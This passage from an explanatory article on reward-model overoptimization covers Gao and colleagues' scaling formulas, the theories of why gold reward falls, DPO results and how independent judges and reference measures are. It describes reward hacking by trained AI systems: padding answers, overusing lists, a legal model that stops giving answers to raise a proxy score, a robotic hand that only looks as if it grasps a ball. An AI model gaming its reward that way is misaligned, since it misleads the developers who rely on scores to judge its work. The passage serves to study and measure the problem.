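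This correction matters if researchers compare best-of-n with another method at the same KL divergence. It matters less for the best-of-n results themselves. The formula assigns one value of *d* to each n, so a curve that fits gold reward against *d* also correctly describes how gold reward changes with n.

### The best-of-n formula and its peak

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold reward under best-of-n follows

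R = d(α − βd)

where R is the gain over the starting model. The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the later decline pulls it down. Both depend on the proxy, and researchers estimate them from the gold rewards they have measured.

Multiplying out the formula gives R = αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero when

d = α/(2β)

Putting this value back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

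R = α²/(4β)

A caption in the paper gives the maximum score as α/2β, but that is the distance at which the score peaks. At twice that distance, the gold reward is back to zero and all the benefit of optimisation is gone.

The example in the table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to make the arithmetic easy.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
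| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gold reward peaks at 1.0, where d = 2 and n is about 147. Choosing among four answers gives almost two-thirds of that gain. After the peak, the gold reward declines slowly as n increases, and the developer has to generate about 400 times as many answers as at the peak to lose a third of the gain. The proxy reward of the selected answers keeps rising throughout the decline.

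### The reinforcement learning formula and its peak

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was

R = d(α − β log d)

The slope is now α − β log d − β. It is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at

d = e^(α/β − 1)

At this distance the bracket in the formula equals β, which makes the height of the peak

R = β × e^(α/β − 1)

The coefficients are not interchangeable with those for best-of-n. With another invented pair, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at about 0.90 when d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

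The gold reward falls less steeply under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. When *d* is twice its value at the peak, the reinforcement learning formula gives 61 per cent of the maximum gain, whatever the coefficients, whereas the best-of-n formula gives zero. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward returns to zero when *d* is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

The formula can't be right at very small distances, because its slope becomes infinite as *d* approaches zero. That would mean the first tiny change to the model improves it at an unlimited rate. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log *d* with log(1 + *d*), which solves this problem but predicts results at larger distances substantially worse. They also tried a power of *d*, which needs an extra coefficient, but the best fits had such small powers that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

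They had no theory to derive either formula from and chose both for their fit to the data. The reinforcement learning formula has since fitted other data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms (2024)* applied it to methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4's judgements as the reference measure.

### Predicting results at n = 60,000

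A flexible formula can fit known results, so predicting new data is a harder test. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, the formula predicted the gold rewards well.

This is impressive for such a simple formula. In the invented example, the gold reward has fallen only from 1.00 to 0.95 by n = 1,000. A researcher who stopped there would have to predict most of the decline from a slight bend in the curve.

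For reinforcement learning, the researchers estimated the coefficients from results at small distances and checked the formula at larger ones. This check is weaker evidence because they had already seen the results at larger distances when they chose the formula.

Few developers would generate 60,000 answers to every prompt. WebGPT, an OpenAI system that answered questions by browsing the web, used up to 64, which is about 3.2 nats by the formula. Generating 60,000 is useful because it takes best-of-n to distances that reinforcement learning reaches easily. OpenAI reports that in its earlier work on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

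### One riddle from the experiment

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be erratic. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a proxy with 12 million parameters selected as n increased.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
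| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward can only rise or stay the same as the pool grows, because best-of-n always keeps the highest-scoring answer. The gold reward rises, drops below zero and recovers. By n = 30, the proxy has already scored a worse answer above the correct one, a sponge. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scores the pothole slightly above the sponge.

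This riddle alone is not enough to tell whether optimisation was helping or hurting. Averaging over many prompts removes most of this unevenness and leaves the rise and fall that the formulas describe.

### Larger proxies and more data

To isolate the effect of proxy size, the researchers kept the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and trained every proxy on 90,000 comparisons. Larger proxies produced better gold rewards. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, so results from small proxies could help predict the peak gold reward for larger ones. The researchers left out two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because they did little better than guessing and did not follow the trend.

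Under reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for every proxy, and larger proxies did better because their β was smaller. The peak is very sensitive to β. In the invented example with α = 0.5, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 35 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.07. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore allow much more optimisation before the gold reward starts to fall.

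The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that their method underestimates overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model's size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons as training data, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences hardly better than chance, and optimising against them brought little gain. Above that threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, although the researchers say this contradicts some of their other internal results and may be peculiar to this experiment.

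The researchers checked whether the proxies with little data simply needed more training. They measured how well the proxies predicted comparisons they had set aside, using a loss for which lower is better and guessing scores 0.693.

| Training | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The last two rows involve the same amount of training, but only the row with new comparisons shows a clear improvement. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times also made no difference to the gold reward after optimisation.

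Gao and colleagues suspected that this loss alone might determine how well a proxy withstands optimisation. If so, a small proxy with plenty of data and a large one with less data would hold up equally well when their losses were equal, and developers could judge a reward model without optimising against it. The results supported this idea only weakly.

The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the researchers did not find a formula relating them to the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the peak gold reward grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If so, extra data keeps helping, but each further gain requires many times more data.

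### A larger language model

A more capable language model might find a proxy's mistakes sooner, much as a cleverer student might spot patterns in old test papers sooner. The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy for both.

The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the proxy–gold gap was almost the same size. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. After the same number of reinforcement learning steps, the larger model had moved less far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

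This is somewhat reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are small. Gao and colleagues note that their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they caution against extrapolating the formulas to models that are.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Developers often try to prevent overoptimization by subtracting a *KL penalty* from the reward. The penalty grows as the language model moves further from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues used one partly to keep the summaries similar to those on which they had trained the reward model.

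Gao and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths, using a language model and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without a penalty. A strong penalty made the model settle closer to its starting point, but stopping the training early without a penalty would have given the same gold reward.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence with no matching improvement in the gold reward, so the proxy–gold gap widened. A developer who looked only at the proxy reward would conclude that the penalty had made training more efficient, even though the answers were no better.

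The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments. They are cautious about the result because they saw signs that it could depend heavily on the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. Their training algorithm also limits how much the model can change in each update, which slows its movement away from the starting point. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

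### Fresh labels between rounds

Another common safeguard is to stop periodically, collect new comparisons on the optimised model's answers and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but they used their formula to estimate its effect.

Suppose that a developer covers a total distance *d* in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. Each round covers a distance of d/k. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

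R = k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Using k rounds instead of one adds βd log k to the gold reward. With the invented coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a single round reaches its peak gold reward of 0.90 at d ≈ 4.5, while four rounds over the same distance reach about 2.1.

This estimate is probably too optimistic. Adding rounds makes each round shorter, and the formula is least reliable at short distances, where it exaggerates how fast the gold reward rises. The researchers acknowledge that the formula must break down beyond some number of rounds, which they leave to future work. The formula makes it plausible that fresh labels help, but it doesn't support a gain of that size.

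### Comparing the two methods of optimisation

Reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-n because each update builds on the last. Without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n only selects among answers that the starting model would write anyway, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

A large KL divergence need not mean a large effect on either reward. If a language model started using one of two equally good synonyms more often, its divergence would increase without making its answers better or worse. A targeted change could alter its behaviour substantially with only a small divergence. So a gold reward that peaks at 4 nats under best-of-n and at 20 nats under reinforcement learning doesn't show that reinforcement learning is safer.

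The proxy reward is a better basis for comparison because both methods optimise it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had a larger proxy–gold gap at first, meaning it needed a higher proxy reward to match the gold reward of best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. Which method looks better therefore depends on how much the developer plans to optimise.

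### The proxy reward is harder to predict

The researchers also looked for a formula for the proxy reward but did not find a satisfactory one. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to *d*, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly because they bend slightly. For both methods, curves fitted to the results at small distances consistently underestimated the proxy reward at larger distances.

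The experiment therefore predicts when the gold reward will decline better than it predicts how wide the proxy–gold gap will become. But to use those predictions, a developer needs α and β, which are estimated from gold rewards measured at several distances. Outside an experiment, the developer usually has only the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the gold reward peaks and so doesn't show that the answers have started to get worse.

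## Why the gold reward stalls or falls

The 2022 formulas describe the rise and fall of the gold reward but do not explain it. Part of the explanation is statistical. If a proxy contains errors, choosing the answers with the highest proxy rewards also favours answers that the proxy overrates. This creates a gap between proxy and gold reward but, under simple assumptions about the errors, never lowers the gold reward. Researchers have proposed several causes for the decline itself.

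### Selection on noise

Suppose that an answer's proxy reward is its gold reward X plus an error Z that has nothing to do with how good the answer is. An answer at the top of the ranking is probably there partly because it is good and partly because its error is large and positive. Gao and colleagues worked out how much each contributes. If X and Z both average zero over the starting model's answers,

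expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With equal variances, half the proxy gain is real. The table shows what best-of-n would then produce, in SDs of the gold reward.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

The gap widens as n grows, even though nothing has exploited the proxy, and the gold reward keeps rising. "Noise" here means an error that stays the same each time the proxy scores a given answer, so scoring the answer again would not remove it.

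The same thing happens when someone picks the school with the best results on one test. That school will usually do less well on a second test, even if no teacher drilled its students. Audits that average over all schools avoid this problem because they do not select schools by their scores.

The formula is exact if X and Z are independent and normally distributed. It is approximately right if they are independent, X is normal, and Z stays within a narrow range. In either case the gold reward rises whenever the proxy reward does. Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall while the proxy reward rose, so at least one of these assumptions was wrong in their experiment.

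They use this result to interpret the coefficients of their formulas. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. If it rises by 1.5 for each unit of *d* while the gold reward initially rises by 1.0 (the coefficient α), selection on noise accounts for the 0.5 difference, and the error variance would be half the gold variance. The coefficient β reflects whatever causes the gold reward to decline. They estimate the benefit of fresh labels from β alone, so by that reasoning new labels between rounds would not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise.

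Some systematic errors also behave like noise, widening the gap between proxy and gold rewards without lowering the gold reward. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a proxy may learn to reward length. If padding does not affect the quality of an answer, optimisation will make answers longer and raise the proxy reward while the gold reward stays the same.

### Answers unlike the training data

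Gao and colleagues expect most of the decline in gold reward to come from answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. The proxy learns from answers that the starting model wrote. As optimisation continues, the language model's answers become less like them, and the patterns the proxy learned may no longer hold.

Length can illustrate this too, using invented figures. Suppose that longer answers are better up to 200 words and worse after that, but the proxy was trained only on answers of 50 to 150 words. It learns a straight line, in which longer is always better.

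| Words | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 150 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 2.38 |
| 300 | 1.50 | 3.38 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 4.38 |

For answers of 50 to 150 words, the proxy is never wrong by more than 0.13, so a check on new answers of ordinary length would find only small errors. As optimisation makes the answers longer, the gold reward rises to 2.00 and then falls to zero. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments with InstructGPT prompts, optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

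The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives much the same account. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Later, strong optimisation moves the model towards kinds of answer that the reward model's training comparisons hardly covered.

The evidence from 2022 for this explanation is indirect. β shrank smoothly as the proxies got larger, which Gao and colleagues interpret as larger proxies scoring unfamiliar answers more accurately. But a larger proxy may also capture aspects of quality that a small one misses, even in familiar answers. The experiment did not separate these possibilities.

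### A proxy that leaves something out

A proxy can also fail because it leaves out something that matters. If it rewards a confident tone but not accuracy, the language model can at first become more fluent without becoming less accurate. Once the easy improvements run out, improving the tone further may require giving up accuracy, for instance by replacing careful claims with confident ones.

When a proxy omits a quality, the gold reward falls only if that quality gets worse by enough to outweigh the improvement elsewhere. In the earlier example of a mathematics test that covered only fractions and percentages, the average over all four skills would have fallen only if geometry and graphs had lost more than the tested skills gained. Gao and colleagues point to a theoretical model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which a proxy leaves out some features. In toy environments, the model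 produces curves very similar to theirs, and under certain conditions the loss has no limit.

Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to what a score leaves out. They argue that a single score has to compress many goals, so it gives the same reward to different behaviour, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one that looks just as good. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. They call reward hacking inevitable, which is too strong. Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that one number can be enough to rank the answers to a particular task perfectly. Reward hacking starts when the score misjudges some answers and the optimiser can reach them.

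### Rare but enormous errors

The noise formula assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what happens when they are more common. The paper calls a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are one example.

Suppose that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so only one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. Now suppose the language model is changed so that five answers in a thousand have an error that large, and the rest stay as they were. The average proxy reward rises by at least 5, but the KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats. If the threshold is a million instead of a thousand, five answers in a million are enough for the same gain, and the KL divergence is about 0.00014 nats. Higher thresholds make it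 possible to reach any average proxy reward with as little divergence as one likes.

If the chance of an error above x were e^−x, the first of these changes would require about 5 nats, and raising the threshold would not reduce that amount.

In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the answers stay the same, so the gold reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward is light-tailed, some models with KL divergence close to zero have an arbitrarily high proxy reward but a gold reward no better than the starting model's. This result does not require the error to be independent of quality. It doesn't show that training will find such models, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that training would let the KL divergence grow as well.

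They also studied a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts only answers with a proxy reward above some threshold. Here they assume that error and gold reward are independent, that the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense, and that the gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the threshold rises, the average gold reward of the accepted answers eventually returns to its starting value, because nearly all of them pass due to large errors. Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore make the average rise and then fall, but not below its starting value, because a better answer always has a better chance of passing.

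If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and the gold reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the gold reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. For random strings of text, the smaller model's rewards were also roughly normal, but the larger model's distribution was ambiguous. An automated search for strings with extreme rewards found none worth exploiting, since using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have increased the KL divergence by about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

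The search and the tests make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for an ordinary decline. However, the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than the error. Kwa and colleagues suggest that in the 2022 experiment the errors depended on quality, so that the answers the proxy overrated most were also worse. They cannot rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors and the open ones did not.

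### When errors depend on quality

A weak form of dependence between the proxy's error and the gold reward is enough to make the gold reward fall. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, gold rewards are normally distributed with an SD of 1. The proxy is exact for answers with gold rewards below −1 or above 1, and has a normally distributed error with an SD of 2 for the rest. It is right on average at every level of gold reward, and none of its errors are heavy-tailed.

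In the example, answers with a proxy reward above 1 have an average gold reward of about 0.74. For answers above 3, the average is about 0.34, because excellent answers are rarer than mediocre ones with a large error. As the threshold rises further, the average should climb slowly back towards 1, since the better mediocre answers are still more likely to pass, although Kwa and colleagues say it tends to zero. Either way, the gold reward falls over a range of thresholds that a developer might well reach, and it never grows without limit.

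Wahi shows that the location of the errors can also change the shape of the curve. His example has only five possible outputs, so he can calculate everything exactly.

| Output | Share of starting answers | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

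The starting model's average true reward is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two poor outputs that the starting model rarely produces, so best-of-n first selects output c more often, and the true reward rises to 0.68 at n = 8. As n grows further, output e appears often enough to be selected. The true reward falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and then approaches 0.10.

Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is also the worst. The true reward drops to 0.18 at n = 2 and then falls towards zero, so even a little optimisation does harm. Wahi also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found conditions under which the true reward rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls at once, or falls and then recovers.

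Keeping the optimised model close to the starting one gives some protection if the error is bounded. When the largest and smallest errors differ by M, the gap can grow by at most

M × √(KL/2)

With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02 nats, the gap can widen by at most 0.1. This limit rules out the extreme result for heavy tails, which needs unlimited errors. But a larger shift is not always worse. In another of Wahi's examples, a shift of 0.013 nats towards an overrated output widens the gap, while a shift of 0.28 nats away from it narrows the gap.

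### Noisier labels and more data

Later experiments varied the 2022 design. Coste and colleagues added label noise in a similar set-up and found that combining several proxies reduced overoptimization (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2024).

Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels on newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They drew each noisy label at random, with probabilities based on the gold scores, and this changed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels. Their rule is that the peak gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With noisy labels, it still explained 95 to 96 per cent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 97 to 99 per cent without noise.

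Their theory gives a reason for this growth. It treats the gold reward of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with an SD of σ. The gain then cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is now the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. However hard the developer optimises, the best that anyone can do is to pick the best relevant answer among those 2M.

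If every answer is relevant, 600 comparisons support about 7 nats of useful optimisation and 300,000 support about 13. This 500-fold increase in data raises the maximum gain by 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

This theory predicts that further optimisation stops raising the gold reward once the data run out, but nothing in the formula makes the reward fall. Aouad and colleagues accept that it can fall in practice, and their fits cover only the height of the peak. Their assumption that rewards are normally distributed is also only approximate, since the gold scores they examined for four prompts were all skewed towards low values. For the smallest proxies, a curve based on the plain logarithm fitted about as well as one based on its square root.

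### Training without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly, making the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, two related methods that use different loss functions. The experiments covered three model sizes from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven settings for how far training could shift the model from its starting point. The task was again summarising Reddit posts, and the measure was how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

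With all three methods, performance rose and then fell. When the settings let models change a lot, they did best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data, then got worse. The smallest model declined almost immediately. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so a fall is not inevitable within the range that researchers usually test.

These results complicate the explanation based on unfamiliar answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward model's mistakes on new answers feed back into training. DPO and its relatives train on a fixed set of pairs, without a reward model that could misjudge new answers. The study instead attributes the decline to how little the training objective constrains the model. Many different models satisfy the same set of comparisons, including some that give high probability to poor answers the comparisons don't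 cover.

Length did not fully explain the decline in win rate either. Correcting for length changed how the win rate varied with KL divergence but did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

### Flat rewards and falling accuracy

A reference measure can also stay level while the outputs get much worse. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. During training, the average proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward (+1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer) stayed near zero.

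On 320 separate questions, however, the share of correct answers fell from 50 to 7 per cent because the model had largely stopped answering. It gave a clear yes or no 90 per cent of the time before training and 11 per cent afterwards. The reported shares imply that the average true reward fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03, because the model had begun close to chance and its right and wrong answers nearly cancelled out. If the researchers had scored missing answers as wrong, the average would have fallen from 0 to −0.86. Whether the experiment shows a plateau or a steep decline therefore depends on how they scored missing answers.

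Truncation may be part of the cause. Sahoo and Shenk cut every response off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while the proxy rewarded length up to about 308 words. The instructions asked for the yes or no at the end, so the cutoff would remove it from a long response. A test with a higher limit could show whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer, but they have not run one.

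There is no sign that accuracy improved early in training. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. One would expect this from a proxy that gives no credit for correctness. The study is a clear example of omission, but it used one model, one training run and one version of the proxy, so it provides little evidence about reward models that learn from people's preferences.

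Wahi reports a similar gap from revising a prompt, without any training. Changing the instructions of a working system raised the share of its explanations that an automated judge approved from 23 to 80 per cent, mainly because the explanations adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system did not become more precise at identifying defects. Because this was a single change, the result does not show whether further optimisation of the prompt would have caused a decline.

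### How well the 2022 formulas have held up

The gold reward has also risen and then fallen with other training methods, other models and a different judge. The evidence for a specific formula is weaker. For DPO and its relatives, the reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d*, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data support using *d* as the scale but cannot distinguish between the two 2022 formulas. Both formulas were also fitted to existing results here, unlike the original prediction for n = 60,000.

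Some theory now supports the first part of the curve. Aouad and colleagues used the KL divergence to derive a limit of σ√(2K), which is proportional to *d*, like the initial rise in the best-of-n formula. If their assumptions hold and the gold reward has an SD of 1, α can be at most about 1.4, even for a perfect proxy.

The falling part has no comparable derivation, and it cannot be right at every distance. Both formulas predict a loss that grows without limit as distance increases, but a win rate cannot go below zero, and in Wahi's example with proxy A the true reward levels off at 0.10. The formulas are best treated as summaries of the range researchers have measured, and their coefficients must be re-estimated for each new proxy.

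## How independent the reference measure is

Comparing two measures cannot reveal an error that both of them make. Suppose that each measured gain has three parts:

gain on the high-stakes test = g + s + u

gain on the audit test = g + s + v

where g is the real gain in the domain, s is the error that the tests share, and u and v are the errors peculiar to each. Subtracting one gain from the other leaves u − v, and the shared error disappears. If scores rose by 0.40 SD on the high-stakes test and 0.30 SD on the audit test, the gap is 0.10 SD. The real gain may be 0.30 SD. But if the same trick for eliminating wrong answers works on both tests and is worth 0.20 SD, the real gain is only 0.10 SD, and the two scores look exactly the same.

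*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves the same point for panels of AI models that score answers. If the true quality of each answer were higher by some amount, and every model's error on that answer were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. So neither the scores nor the amount of disagreement between models can show an error that all the models share. To find it, researchers need an outside measure or an extra assumption about the errors.

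An audit reveals more when the reference measure has less in common with the optimised score. The table lists reference measures roughly from least to most independent.

| Reference measure | In schools | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| A second version of the same measure | A parallel form of the test | A reward model trained on the other half of the preference data |
| A different measure of the same kind | NAEP or another publisher's test | A gold reward model |
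| People's judgement of the work | An examiner reading essays | Paid raters |
| New questions with known answers | A test that researchers write themselves | A newly collected test set |
| Later outcomes | College degrees and earnings | Whether people who relied on the answers were better off |

### The other half of the data

The parallel form in the anonymous school district could expose drilling on the actual questions, but not practice on the test's usual topics and layout. Bai, Jones and colleagues ran a similar check on reward models at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained separate reward models on each half of their preference data. They then optimised language models against reward models from the first half and scored the results with reward models from the second.

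The language models and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, every language model trained against the largest reward model. In the other, each trained against a reward model of its own size. The two halves gave similar scores early in training, but later the second half always gave lower ones. The gap was smaller with larger reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that performance improved on both scores, so the check found a gap between them but no decline in either.

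This check catches errors that depend on which comparisons fell in the first half. It misses errors that come from the way the data were collected, because both halves have the same source. Bai and colleagues describe such a problem from an earlier stage of their project. Their chatbots often recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. When collecting data on harmful requests, the researchers had asked workers to pick the more harmful of two answers. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but not what a thoughtful reply to a difficult request looks like. A reward model trained on the other half would very likely have had the same flaw.

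In another example, two answers responded to a question about American elections. One admitted to not knowing. The other claimed to have searched the web and said a candidate needs 250 electoral votes to win, when the number is 270. Anthropic's reward models strongly preferred the false answer. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of reward models may fail in the same way, so they call the split-data experiments inconclusive. They consider it more rigorous to have people compare versions of the language model from different points in training, but this is slower and more expensive.

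### Separately trained reward models

A gold model is more like a different test than a parallel form of the same test, because it has its own training data. But the gold and proxy models that Gao and colleagues used in 2022 all came from the GPT-3 family. The researchers warn that their results might not transfer to real training because reward models may be substantially correlated with each other.

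They also note that human labels can differ from what people actually want, a source of error their experiment leaves out. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. A gold model trained on the same viewers' judgments would have given it a high score.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google measured how much separately trained reward models share errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. For each of three tasks, they then turned every language model into five reward models, again with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per size.

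On ordinary validation data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the researchers used the models to select answers, two reward models with different pretraining chose a different best-of-16 answer more than half the time. When one model had picked an answer, models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate it, while models with different pretraining gave it significantly lower scores. Models from the same pretraining run therefore share errors, even when their later training differs.

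The choice of judge also affected how much damage the researchers could detect. They compared a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the proxies, with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those data. After reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's judgements showed further optimisation making the answers worse in more cases than the reward model's did. A gold model trained on the same preference data as the proxy can therefore make optimisation look safer than it is.

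Some errors appeared in every reward model. Training a chatbot to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50 per cent with three of the five reward models, and also with the average of all five. In the human preference data, lists made up about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and avoided numerical errors by leaving out numbers.

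### Adding more judges

If different reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Coste and colleagues combined five small reward models and scored the results with a gold model of 7 billion parameters. When they used the lowest of the five scores, or subtracted a penalty for disagreement among the models, they saw no decline in the gold reward under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With reinforcement learning, they also needed a small KL penalty.

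Eisenstein and colleagues were less hopeful about combining reward models. It helped, especially when the models had different pretraining, but it did not stop the lists or the long summaries. A penalty for disagreement does nothing when all five models overrate the same answer. The study used human preferences instead of labels from a gold model, and it examined what the optimised models wrote as well as the scores.

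More recent work supports this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with several models judging its solutions instead of an answer key. The share of correct solutions rose at first, then fell with further training while the judges' combined reward kept rising.

There is a formula for how much a panel of judges is worth. If J judges have equally large errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them, they are worth

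J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ.

The estimate of 1.5 may be too low. Afrin and Shihab measured each model's error against another AI judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all four models share. When they compared two such outside judges, the judges' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. The result of an audit on open-ended prompts could therefore depend heavily on which judge the researchers chose.

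Another test used 120 mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and one was selected using the average score from five judges. The selected answer was right for 10 per cent of the problems, although at least one of the 32 was right for about 37 per cent. Panels of five selected correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. The language model solved only about 3 per cent of problems per attempt, so stronger models may give different results.

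### Human raters

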